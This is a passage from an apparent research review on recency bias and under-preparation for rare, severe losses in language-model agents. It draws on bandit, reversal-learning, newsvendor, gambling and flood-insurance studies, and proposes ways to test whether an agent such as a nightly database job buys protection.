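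But information that is easy to recover may have little influence on the model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues also tracked the model's internal estimate of which of two known strategies the opponent was using. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by the same amount each time it saw a given action, no matter how late in the game. Llama's estimate shifted by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones, even though the latest action was among the easiest to recover.

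### Models that barely react to a loss

Some models also respond only weakly to recent losses. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, models repeatedly chose between two planets, saw only the chosen planet's result, and rarely switched after getting no reward. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% of failures at the lowest temperature, DeepSeek after 2% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. Rarely switching can be reasonable, because a model that has found the better planet should usually ignore one bad result. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, switching would not have changed the expected reward.

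Sticking with the same choice leads to losses when the odds reverse. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a similar game in which each choice won or lost 100 coins. The two planets' chances of a win were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The odds changed once the model had mostly chosen the target planet, or after 16 trials at the latest, following either a set cycle or a random order. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule. The human figures come from an earlier experiment.

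| Player | Switches after a loss (cycle / random) | Trials on the old favourite after a reversal (cycle / random) | Wins out of 250 (cycle / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 3.8% | 20 / 27 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% / 21% | 7 / 10 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7 / 11 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 50% | 3 | 137 |

All three models stayed after more than 93% of wins. Since each pair of odds averages 50%, choosing at random would yield 125 wins on average. DeepSeek won fewer under both schedules, and GPT-5.2 won fewer under the fixed cycle. More sensitivity to the latest result would have helped, because when the odds are 80% and 20%, a win-stay lose-shift player leaves the better planet after 20% of visits and the worse one after 80%, so it is on the better planet about 80% of the time.

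DeepSeek's figures of 20 and 27 trials probably overstate how slow it was. No set of odds lasted longer than 16 trials, so the counts must extend past the next change in odds, sometimes into a period when the old favourite was the better choice again. The switching rates don't have this problem, because Wang and colleagues counted only pairs of trials with the same odds.

Two other studies seem to bear on rigidity, but both are hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, models sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice. Every model except DeepSeek beat people, yet more than half of these models' errors came from sticking to an old rule. Even an excellent player has to make an error under the old rule to discover that it has changed, so these errors aren't strong evidence of rigidity. In *Abstract representational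 geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), models and people did the opposite, reversing all their responses after one error. But this result covers only sessions that the researchers selected for high accuracy on the trial after the first error, so the fast recovery is partly a result of that selection.

### Does the type of feedback explain the conflict?

When Horowitz and Plonsky showed GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the payoffs of both options, the models strongly tended to choose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. The models that barely reacted to losses saw only the payoff of the option they chose, so the same decision rule could produce both results.

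Suppose a model picks the option with the better latest known payoff, and repeats its last choice if the two are equal. With full feedback, this is the last-winner rule, except when there are ties. With partial feedback in the planet game, the model leaves a planet only after a loss, so that planet's latest known payoff is a loss. Once the new planet also produces a loss, the two are tied, and the model stays there and never switches again.

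The explanation depends on what models do after a tie, and the matched-payoff task provides some evidence. In that task, option B paid more than A on half the trials, and neither paid anything on the rest. Consider a model that takes B whenever B has just paid more and switches whenever neither option has paid. If b is the share of trials on which it chooses B, then

b = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − b)

so b is 67%. It would also agree with win-stay lose-shift on 83% of trials. Gemini 1.5 Flash in the chat format had exactly these two rates. When Gemini read its history as a log, it chose B 96% of the time and agreed with win-stay lose-shift on 52% of trials. A last-winner model that stays after ties would have rates near 100% and 50%.

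Gemini apparently switched after ties in a chat but stayed after them when reading a log. Both planet studies gave the models a log, and in those studies a model that followed the last winner and stayed after ties would seldom switch. The difference in feedback could therefore explain the conflict for a model like Gemini.

Hiding the other option's payoff doesn't work as a test for GPT-4o mini in the chat format, which mostly followed win-stay lose-shift in the rare-gain task, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. Such a model should switch after nearly every loss whether or not it sees the other payoff. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) gives an example of the larger GPT-4o persisting with win-stay lose-shift in a repeated-choice task and missing the overall pattern.

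The full-feedback study and the planet studies have no models in common and also differ in prompt and type of feedback, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. Running the rare-loss task twice on one current model, once showing the payoff of the option it didn't choose and once hiding it, would test that effect directly.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of feedback on one model in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*. They had Claude 1.2 choose between slot machines and fitted separate learning rates for results that were better and worse than expected. With partial feedback, the rates were 0.86 for better results and 0.08 for worse ones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.93, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it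 back below 0.5.

When Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and bad news counted for more than good. For both machines, the model learned most from results that supported its choice. Full feedback therefore doesn't remove the asymmetry, and a loss on the chosen option can still count for too little.

This kind of learning can hide a rare loss from an agent that reacts strongly to recent results. If a loss has probability q, the agent's average estimate of that probability settles at

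qα₋ / (qα₋ + (1 − q)α₊)

where α₊ is the learning rate for good news and α₋ the rate for bad news. With Claude's rates of 0.86 and 0.08, a 10% risk counts as about 1%, and the database agent's 2% risk counts as about 0.2%. An agent with these rates would make backups for two nights after a failure and then stop. If the two rates were equal, the average estimate would be correct, however high they were. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since Schubert and colleagues fitted the rates to an old model in a game where losses were common.

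The asymmetry disappeared for results that Claude read as someone else's. A tester can use this as a control by showing the agent the same log twice, once as its own record and once as another agent's. Recency would affect both versions equally, so if a failure has more effect in the second version, the agent was discounting it in the first because it followed from its own choice.

Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks to earn as much as possible in these games, and the networks developed the same asymmetry. Learning this way may therefore be a good strategy in some environments, though the games did not include a rare, severe loss.

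Wang and colleagues fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses to the newer models. DeepSeek-V3.2 again learned very little from losses, with a rate of about 0.03. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to learn equally from wins and losses, with a rate of about 0.25 for each. But when the researchers used a formula in which each result also changed the estimate for the other planet, Gemini's rates under the fixed cycle became 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. Whether Gemini appears to discount losses therefore depends on the formula. Neither formula included a tendency to repeat choices regardless of results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a tendency could account for some of the persistence.

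### Repeated choices

The effect of repetition is easiest to isolate in a record that shows the payoffs of both options. The tester changes only which options are marked as the agent's past choices and keeps every payoff the same. If the model's next choice changes to match the marked choices, the model is perseverating. A model that simply picks the option that paid more in the last round would choose the same option in both versions.

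A model may also copy the choice that appears most often in its history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten buttons. They generated a history of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded what three sizes of Gemma 2 did next. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

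The repeated button was also always the latest one, so copying the last line would give a similar result. But Schmied and colleagues found that the small model became more certain as the repetitions increased, which copying the last line alone wouldn't explain. A tester could fully separate the effects of repetition and recency by putting the repeated presses early in the history and ending it with a different button.

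The 27-billion-parameter model instead settled on the best option it had tried and left others untested. With ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried only about 65% of the buttons, even when it reasoned before choosing. With partial feedback, this greediness can produce a hot stove effect, which is easy to mistake for a long memory of early losses. Training on such games doesn't necessarily help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models were more likely than the original model to abandon the best option for good.

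### Names, positions and stated beliefs

The names of options can affect a model's choices more than their results do. *Semantic Bandits* tested models on three options that each gave a fixed reward, so trying each one once would have revealed the best. It scored models from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B scored between 0.71 and 0.90 across three scenarios, and OLMo-3.1-32B between 0.79 and 1. With random strings as names, Qwen scored about 0.16 and OLMo 0.29 to 0.47. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, scoring 0.17 to 0.27 with the misleading labels and 0.15 with random strings, but it reached 0.56 when the labels were replaced with misleading clothing descriptions. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between these scores may be due to chance.

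In the database test, "full backup" sounds prudent and "skip backup" sounds careless. If the names alone lead a model to make the backup every time, moving the failure earlier or later in the history can't change its choice, and the test would miss a real recency effect. Using random strings as option names and stating the costs separately reduces this problem. The tester should also run the test with the original names, because the working agent will read those.

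Single-letter labels can also bias a model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues found that when action A was the best response to the model's own estimate of its opponent, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was best, the probabilities were much lower and more spread out. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the first position in the list. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports a strong first-round preference for certain decks in a card game. Periodically shuffling the decks reduced this preference but did not remove it.

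Feedback can override such preferences when one option is clearly better. Wang and colleagues changed the planets' names and their order, and the models still learned at a similar rate. In the rare-loss task, where the options are nearly equal on average, a small preference can more easily determine the choice.

A claim in the prompt can also keep affecting a model's choices after the evidence turns against it. *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies* describes a game in which Sam was the better of two opponents to play against until the odds reversed for a second block of 40 trials. Some prompts included a comment such as "Sam is not very good at this game". Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 all responded less to the reversal when the prompt included such a comment. The effect was largest in GPT 5.2 and Grok.

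A line in the instructions calling the system reliable could also lead the database agent to dismiss a failure on night 48. That would reduce backups in all three versions of the log, so the tester should judge recency by comparing the versions, not by the overall backup rate.

The statement that the odds are fixed is also an instruction of this kind, so the reordering test is worth running with and without it. If outcome order matters only without the statement, the model may have been treating recent nights as evidence that the risk had changed. If order still matters with it, the model is giving some nights more weight than the evidence justifies.

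## Testing whether a model prepares for rare, severe losses

To find out whether a model prepares for disasters, a tester has to offer it protection at a price and see when it buys. An estimate of how the model weights past nights isn't enough to show whether it will pay for a backup.

No published study appears to have used repeated choices to test whether a model prepares for a severe loss with a probability of 1% or less. Horowitz and Plonsky's rare-loss task comes closest, but its loss was only 10 points and occurred on a tenth of trials. *InsurAgent* (2025) is closer in subject because it has Llama-3.3 70B simulate people's decisions about flood insurance, but this tests what the model expects people to do, not how it would protect itself. The other evidence is indirect and comes from studies of people facing floods and storms, and of models that ordered stock, gambled or used risky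 tools.

### Turning the gamble into a protective choice

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes a protective decision as a choice between a sure cost, such as an insurance premium, and a chance of a much larger one. Suppose protection costs c and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. By expected value, it is worth buying when

p × L > c

For the database backup, p × L is $100 and c is $40.

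A repeated gamble can take the same form. Suppose a model chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −200 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so the safe 0 is better. Subtracting 1 from every payoff turns this into an insurance problem. Protection now costs 1, while going without it loses nothing with probability 0.99 and 201 in a disaster. The expected loss without protection is 2.01, about twice the price of protection.

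The tester should describe the protection in more than one way, such as insurance, a backup or a spare part. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented the same payoffs as a target probability, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. The level of risk at which weaker models acted depended on which version they were given.

The rates that matter are how often the model buys protection before it has seen any disaster, on the trial right after one, and after each number of trials without another. A single average would hide the differences between them. A model that buys protection on 20% of trials might be choosing at random, or it might buy protection for 22 trials after every disaster and never at any other time.

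Varying the price of the backup shows what probability of disaster the model is acting on. If the database agent pays $60 for a backup but refuses at $100, it is acting as if the chance of failure were between 1.2% and 2%. Paying more than $100 is not clearly an error, because an agent that dislikes risk could sensibly do so. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model it tested was risk-averse when deciding whether to accept contracts, so a refusal to pay even the expected loss would be a surprise.

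The tester should score the agent's choices rather than the points it wins. If each trial has a 1% chance of disaster, 61% of 50-trial runs will have no disaster (0.99⁵⁰), and in those runs an agent that never buys protection will finish ahead of one that always buys it. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of models that trade stock options, similarly recommends reporting how deep an agent's losses run and how often it declines to trade alongside its returns, because the differences in the models' returns were too small to separate from chance.

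### How soon a learner drops its protection

The delta rule from the earlier estimates of forgetting shows how a short memory would affect this choice. Suppose a learner starts unprotected and has full feedback, so that it sees whether a disaster would have struck even when it was protected. If W is the total weight of the disasters it remembers, it values going unprotected at about

V = 1 − 201W

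It buys protection whenever W is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A disaster raises W to at least α, the learning rate, and every clean trial then multiplies W by 1 − α. The learner drops its protection after k clean trials, where k is the smallest number for which

α(1 − α)ᵏ < 1/201

With α = 0.3, W is still 0.59% after 11 clean trials but only 0.42% after 12. The learner is therefore exposed whenever the last 12 trials contained no disaster, which happens 89% of the time (0.99¹²).

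| Learning rate α | Trials protected after a disaster | Share of trials exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (last outcome only) | 1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 64% |

These figures leave out the remaining weight of earlier disasters, which would lower the last figure by about two percentage points. Because disasters occur at random, the final column is also the share of disasters that would happen while the learner was unprotected.

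A larger loss hardly changes this. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 200, the learner with α = 0.3 would stay protected for 18 trials instead of 12 and would still be exposed 83% of the time. The tenfold increase adds only six trials because the loss's weight in the learner's estimate shrinks by 30% each trial.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly went back to the gamble one trial after losing 10 points. If they responded to a loss of 200 the same way, they would be exposed to that risk about 99% of the time. But nobody has shown that they respond this way to large losses, and a much larger number in the record might well affect a model's choices for longer.

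#### When the record contains no disaster

Perfect memory doesn't solve the problem either, because the record may not contain a disaster. This is the case for 61% of 50-trial records, and in those the unprotected option looks like a sure gain. The share falls to 37% at 100 trials and 13% at 200. A record needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of containing at least one disaster.

A learner that weights every trial equally and picks the option with the better average so far would be exposed at exactly these rates for up to 200 trials. Just beyond that, its exposure would jump to about 40%, because 201 gains of 1 outweigh a single loss of 200.

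Whether a learner buys protection depends heavily on what it knows in advance. Suppose it knows that a loss of 200 is possible and starts by treating every probability of that loss from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without the loss, it estimates the probability as 1/(n + 2). This estimate stays above the break-even point of 1/201 for the first 198 such trials, so the learner buys protection throughout. This learner is unusually cautious because it starts by putting the risk at 50%, and one that began with a lower estimate could stop sooner. A learner that doesn't know the loss exists has no reason to buy protection.

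A model that goes unprotected before its first disaster may not know that a disaster is possible, so only its behaviour afterwards can reveal forgetting. To separate lack of information from forgetting, a tester could run the task with and without a sentence saying that a loss of 200 is possible. To test for forgetting, the tester could generate many payoff sequences at the true odds and use those with one disaster around trial 50 and at least 60 disaster-free trials after it. A model with α = 0.05 would then have time to drop its protection, whereas it would look permanently cautious if the run ended 20 trials after the disaster.

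### When one disaster causes lasting avoidance

With partial feedback, the same learner can go to the opposite extreme. After a loss of 200, a learner with α = 0.3 values the unprotected option at about −59. If the learner gets no feedback on that option while protected, its estimate stays at −59 and it never chooses that option again.

This is the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that it follows from repeating what has worked. Learners discover that they have overestimated an option by continuing to choose it, but they avoid options they underestimate and so don't discover the mistake. This biases them against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a disappointing option less often without abandoning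 it. A company that sends fewer orders to a supplier after a late delivery still learns about that supplier, but more slowly.

In the gamble with the −200 loss, the best policy is to avoid the unprotected option permanently. A model that chose protection on every trial after its first disaster would therefore look prudent, even though it might only have stopped collecting evidence. Changing the loss to −50 tests this. Going unprotected then earns an average of 0.49 points a trial, so protection is no longer the better choice, but a learner showing the hot stove effect would keep choosing it. If the model still never returns to the unprotected option, its caution in the first version was not good evidence that it had judged the risk correctly.

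Denrell and March also found that slower or less reliable learning weakens the effect, because the learner is more likely to try the option again. They add that such a learner also spends longer on options that really are bad. Forgetting can therefore help under partial feedback and hurt under full feedback, so to find out which applies, a tester has to give the agent the same kind of feedback it would get in its real job. Insurance, like the backup, gives nearly full feedback, but a security filter that silently blocks attacks does not, because the agent that pays for it may never learn how many attacks there were.

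Some evidence suggests that models can get stuck this way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, the agents that delegated almost everything to one peer had committed to it within the first few rounds, whereas a standard exploration algorithm settled on the better peer but still checked the other occasionally. In a single case from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running on Opus 5 tried to fuse two gems in a game, failed, and then worked under a stored lesson that banned any higher-tier fusion.

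### How people prepare for floods and hurricanes

The best evidence on how people protect themselves outside the laboratory comes from flood insurance. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used records of US policies to track purchases after large floods. In communities flooded between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies per person rose 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern repeated when a community flooded again. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) reports a similar short-lived increase in Georgia.

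Premiums did not go up after a flood, so a change in price can't explain the pattern. Most communities also had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have changed a careful estimate only slightly. If a town has flooded in five of the past fifty years, a flood the next year raises the observed rate from 10% to just under 12%.

Gallagher compared the purchases with those of simulated homeowners who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Simulated homeowners who gave all past floods equal weight reacted less to a new flood than real homeowners did, and their reaction faded more slowly. The simulation always fit best when homeowners discounted older floods, using a factor that works like γ in the coin-flip studies.

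Migration could explain much of this without any forgetting, because newcomers may know only about floods since they arrived, which shortens the community's effective record. When Gallagher gave the simulated homeowners a typical rate of migration, equal weighting often fit the data acceptably too. The direct evidence is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but places with high migration did not react more strongly to a flood.

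Dropping insurance is also not obviously a mistake. The government sets most premiums 30% to 40% above the expected damage, so the insurance fails the rule p × L > c, and only people who dislike risk would want it. The rise and fall in purchases is good evidence that recent floods influence people, but weaker evidence that people end up with too little protection.

#### A laboratory test with a known best answer

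Meyer (2012) avoided that uncertainty in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* by setting the prices. In the first of two experiments, 203 students and staff each owned a simulated home worth $50,000 in a hurricane-prone country. They played through three seasons of 10 to 14 storms. Each time a storm formed, they could buy limited protection cheaply or full protection for $2,500. Full protection was the best choice for most storms that came close enough to do damage.

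Participants were fairly good at recognising when they needed no protection, but when full protection was best, they under-invested by 44%. They bought it only 33% of the time in the first season and 50% in the third. Even in the third season, their total costs from damage and protection were nearly three times those of the best policy.

The size of the last loss affected how much protection people bought, and the loss before it had a weaker effect. Whether they bought any depended mainly on how close the storm was and how worried they felt. Recency therefore affected the amount of protection more than the decision to buy it, so a test that only lets a model answer yes or no could miss this effect.

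After each storm, the screen also displayed the damage the participant would have suffered without protection, but this information had no detectable effect on the next purchase. A storm that did no harm because the house was well protected lowered later spending just as much as a storm that missed. If language models behave the same way, a database agent whose backup had just saved the company $5,000 would respond as if nothing had failed that night. A tester can check this by giving a model two logs that are equally good evidence of the failure rate. Both would record a failure on the same night, but a backup would have limited the cost in only one.

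The storms in this experiment were severe but not rare. About half of them threatened the participant's home, and participants could watch each one approach before deciding. So we can learn something from the results about how people respond to losses, but not how they would prepare for an event that happens once in a hundred trials.

Meyer also offers a simple model that explains why more memory might not help. A homeowner decides each year whether to put up storm shutters. The chance of doing so, P, keeps a share m of its old value and moves towards x:

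new P = mP + (1 − m)x

Here x is 1 after a year with a storm. After a quiet year it is d, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the homeowner imagines the loss that could have happened. If storms come with probability p, the long-run average of P is

p + (1 − p)d

(The paper prints this as pd + (1 − p), which swaps the two kinds of year.) In Meyer's example, p and d are both 0.2, so the homeowner puts up shutters in 36% of years, although it would pay to do so every year. The share m doesn't appear in the average, so a longer memory smooths out the rises and falls in protection without changing its overall level. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster and no imagined losses, the homeowner would be protected 1% of the time.

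The delta-rule learner did better with a longer memory because it tracked the size of the loss, whereas this homeowner only strengthens or weakens a habit. Both would show a similar curve of protection after a disaster, so a tester could tell them apart by varying the size of the loss and checking whether the curve changes.

People prepare better when the protection lasts. In the second experiment, 130 new participants could buy permanent improvements, such as shutters, and seasonal ones that expired each year. By the end, their homes had over 80% of full protection, although they were slow to renew the seasonal improvements until another storm arrived.

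People may underprepare for rare, severe losses even when they know the odds. Meyer summarises an experiment by Aric Shafran in which participants knew the exact probabilities of losses and could pay a fixed fee to reduce them. They bought more protection against frequent, small losses than against rare, large ones. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, GPT-4o preferred the card deck with rarer penalties, which would fit a similar tendency, but that task offered no protection to buy.

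### Ordering stock

Spare stock is also a form of protection, since it guards against running out. In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper chooses how many units to order before knowing the demand, and throws away whatever doesn't sell. If each unit sells for a price r and costs k, the best order q is the one for which

P(demand ≤ q) = (r − k) / r

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B for 15 rounds at a time. The prompt said that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Units sold for 12 francs each. When they cost 3 francs, running out was the more expensive mistake, and the best order was 225. When they cost 9 francs, leftovers were more expensive, and the best order was 75. After each round, the models were told the demand and their profit. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Schweitzer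 and Cachon.

| Player | Average order, high margin (best: 225) | Average order, low margin (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

With the high margin, all three models held too little stock, and the two GPT models did about as badly as people. With the low margin, the models held far too much. They mostly ordered a little more than the average demand of about 150, whatever the costs, so their low stock with the high margin is not a general failure to prepare.

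Such orders could come from anchoring on the mean, where an agent starts from 150 and adjusts too little, or from chasing demand, where it moves its order towards the previous round's demand. The average order can't distinguish the two, because an agent that always ordered exactly the last demand would also average about 150. Only chasing demand is a form of recency, and it is clearly an error here, since the prompt gave the range and each round's demand was independent of the last.

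Liu and colleagues measured chasing by checking whether each new order moved from the previous order towards the last demand. The table covers the rounds that followed the largest misses. In each cell, the first figure is for runs that began with the low margin and the second is for those that began with the high one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Player | Changed the order | Moved towards the last demand | Share of changes that were towards it |
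|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% / 100% | 86% / 93% | 92% / 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 92% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 91% |
| LLaMA-8B | 100% / 92% | 69% / 75% | 69% / 82% |
| People | 28% / 41% | 17% / 38% | 58% / 91% |

The models moved their orders towards the last demand far more often than people did. Much of the difference arises because people usually left their orders unchanged. When people who began with the high margin changed their orders, they moved towards the last demand 91% of the time, about as often as the GPT models.

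Anchoring can also look like chasing on this measure. Suppose a model orders 230 units in one round and drifts back towards 150 in the next, regardless of the last demand. Demand was below 230 about three times in four, so the drift will count as a move towards demand about that often. A model that picked its order at random around some fixed number would also move towards demand roughly half the time. The GPT models' rates of 83% to 100% after large misses are high enough to suggest some real chasing, but LLaMA-8B's rates are weaker evidence of it.

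GPT-4o was also inconsistent. After the smallest misses in runs that began with the high margin, it moved away from the last demand 83% of the time, which chasing alone does not easily explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that its anchor influenced it more than the latest signal in those rounds.

A cleaner test would give a model the same history twice and change only the last demand, for example from 20 to 280. A model that anchors on the mean would order about the same amount both times. The difference between the two orders, divided by 260, is the share of that change that the model passes on to its next order.

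The models seem to have struggled partly because they lacked a method for finding the best order. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues supplied the formula for the best order and raised the demand range to between 901 and 1,200, so that every possible order made a profit. GPT-4o's average orders were within two units of the best ones. LLaMA-8B, which sometimes miscalculated the ratio, still ordered 1,002 when it should have ordered 1,125. Because both the formula and the range had changed, the experiment doesn't show which helped GPT-4o.

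The study provides less evidence about rare, severe losses. Its three models all date from 2024 or earlier, and running out of stock was routine. Demand exceeded GPT-4's average high-margin order of 182 units in 39% of rounds. A closer test would give a supplier a 1% chance of failing completely and measure how much emergency stock the model would pay to keep.

### Taking more risk after a loss

Some models take more risk after a loss instead of becoming cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each bet lost 10% on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. When the stake was always $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, 5%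 to 72% did.

After a loss, the models that could choose their stake bet a share of their remaining money that was on average 58% higher than before. This overstates how much they raised their bets, because losing money increases the share even if the stake stays the same. Someone who bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from betting 30% of the balance to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. The measure also counts any decrease as zero, so random variation pushes it up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and treat the number as a measure of exposure rather than bet size.

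In a comparison of betting rules, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when its stake was fixed at $70, 5% when it chose a stake of up to $70 once and kept it, and 85% when it could choose again every round under the same limit. With the fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could choose every round, it played for about 16 rounds. Part of the difference may be mechanical, because a $70 loss leaves only $30 to bet. Still, the result suggests that a model's response to a loss depends on what it can change afterwards.

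Losing was the usual result in this game, so it isn't a test of rare disasters, but it does affect how to design one. If the model can only buy protection or go without, it can't increase its exposure after a loss. Letting it choose how much to insure and how much to put at risk would show whether a disaster makes it more careful or leads it to try to win the money back. The tester should record the amount at risk both in dollars and as a share of the balance.

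### Knowing a risk without acting on it

A model may also recall a disaster, rate the risk correctly and still fail to protect against it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 328 situations in which an agent using simulated tools could do damage, for example by deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. Every model identified the risk more than 98% of the time when given a general description of the situation and the action, and 60% to 88% of the time when given the full record of what an agent had done. When the models had to act in the same situations, they behaved safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

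The gap is probably smaller than these figures imply. All 328 situations were risky, so a model that answered "yes" to every question would have scored 100% on the knowledge test. Tang and colleagues also built the situations from runs in which agents had already done something risky, and counted only the highest safety score as a pass. The low rates therefore don't describe how agents behave in ordinary work. But the models could have behaved more safely than they did, since adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behaviour from 18% to 55%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 16% to 69%.

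None of those situations specified the cost of being cautious, so it is hard to say how much caution would have been right. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They asked six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families for the probability of an event such as a student dropping out. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence along with the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. If offering unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever its own probability is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Some versions presented the choice as insurance or another protective action.

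When the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, they contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Writing out the reasoning first reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still made many errors. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities stated in the direct answers, by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Testers should therefore ask how likely a model thinks a disaster is in a separate conversation, before mentioning any costs.

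Stronger models seem to make decisions that are more consistent with the probabilities they state. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared stated probabilities with decisions in simplified medical diagnoses and found only small discrepancies for the best models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models' decisions to accept contracts roughly followed their own estimates of success. These tasks presented a clear decision and a relevant probability, whereas the agents with simulated tools had to notice the risk while doing something else. The nightly database job is more like the tasks with simulated tools.

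Small inconsistencies could also matter more when the event is rare. The lowest break-even point in the tests of the six small models was 9.1%, compared with 0.8% for the backup. An error of two percentage points would rarely change a decision about a student with a 30% chance of dropping out, but it could reduce an estimate of a 2% chance of failure to zero.

For the database agent, the tester can compare three answers from separate conversations: the number of failures in the log, the chance of a failure tonight, and whether to pay $40 for a backup. If the agent counts two failures and puts the chance at 2% but still skips the backup, it remembers the failures on nights 12 and 70, so a longer memory would not help. If it counts two failures but puts the chance at 0.1%, it has found the evidence and given it too little weight.

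## Agents that carry lessons from one run to the next

In most of the tests so far, the model could read its entire history before choosing. An agent that has worked for months often has to rely on saved notes instead. After each run, it writes notes about that run to a file or database, and before the next run, a search program adds a few of them to the prompt. A failure on night 12 can be missing from the prompt because the agent didn't record it or because the search didn't select it.

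Some agent memories store records of whole runs, and others store lessons a model writes afterwards. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two systems that store lessons. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful runs into step-by-step procedures and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank writes more general advice after both successes and failures, and retrieves only the entries that seem most relevant to the next task.

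### Writing and condensing

Saving only successes is risky when an agent can succeed by luck. If the database agent saved procedures only from nights when nothing went wrong, its memory could contain the steps for an update without a backup but nothing about nights 12 and 70.

*RecMem* (2026) describes a system that writes up an event only after similar events have recurred. With a threshold of two, the database agent would write nothing about failures until night 70. According to the paper, this method could miss rare but critical events, such as a safety instruction that a user gives only once. The system also keeps the raw text, so a search could still find the failure from night 12.

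Rare events are also the easiest to lose when a model condenses its memory. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) compares a set of 191 lessons with a condensed set of 12 rules. DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 2.9 percentage points with the 12 rules and by 9.5 with the full set. The paper attributes the difference to 144 lessons from situations that each occurred only once. Most of these lessons probably had nothing to do with disasters, but the result suggests that lessons from rare situations can still be useful.

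Some agents repeatedly rewrite their whole memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model replaces a long, detailed memory with a much shorter one and its performance drops sharply. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without memory, but its accuracy collapsed as it kept condensing its experience into notes.

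Repeated rewriting can create a recency effect even if the model treats all entries alike. Suppose each nightly rewrite has a 1% chance of permanently dropping any given failure. By night 101, the failure from night 12 has been through 88 rewrites and has a 41% chance of having survived (0.99⁸⁸), while the failure from night 70 has been through 30 and has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰). On average, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99 per night.

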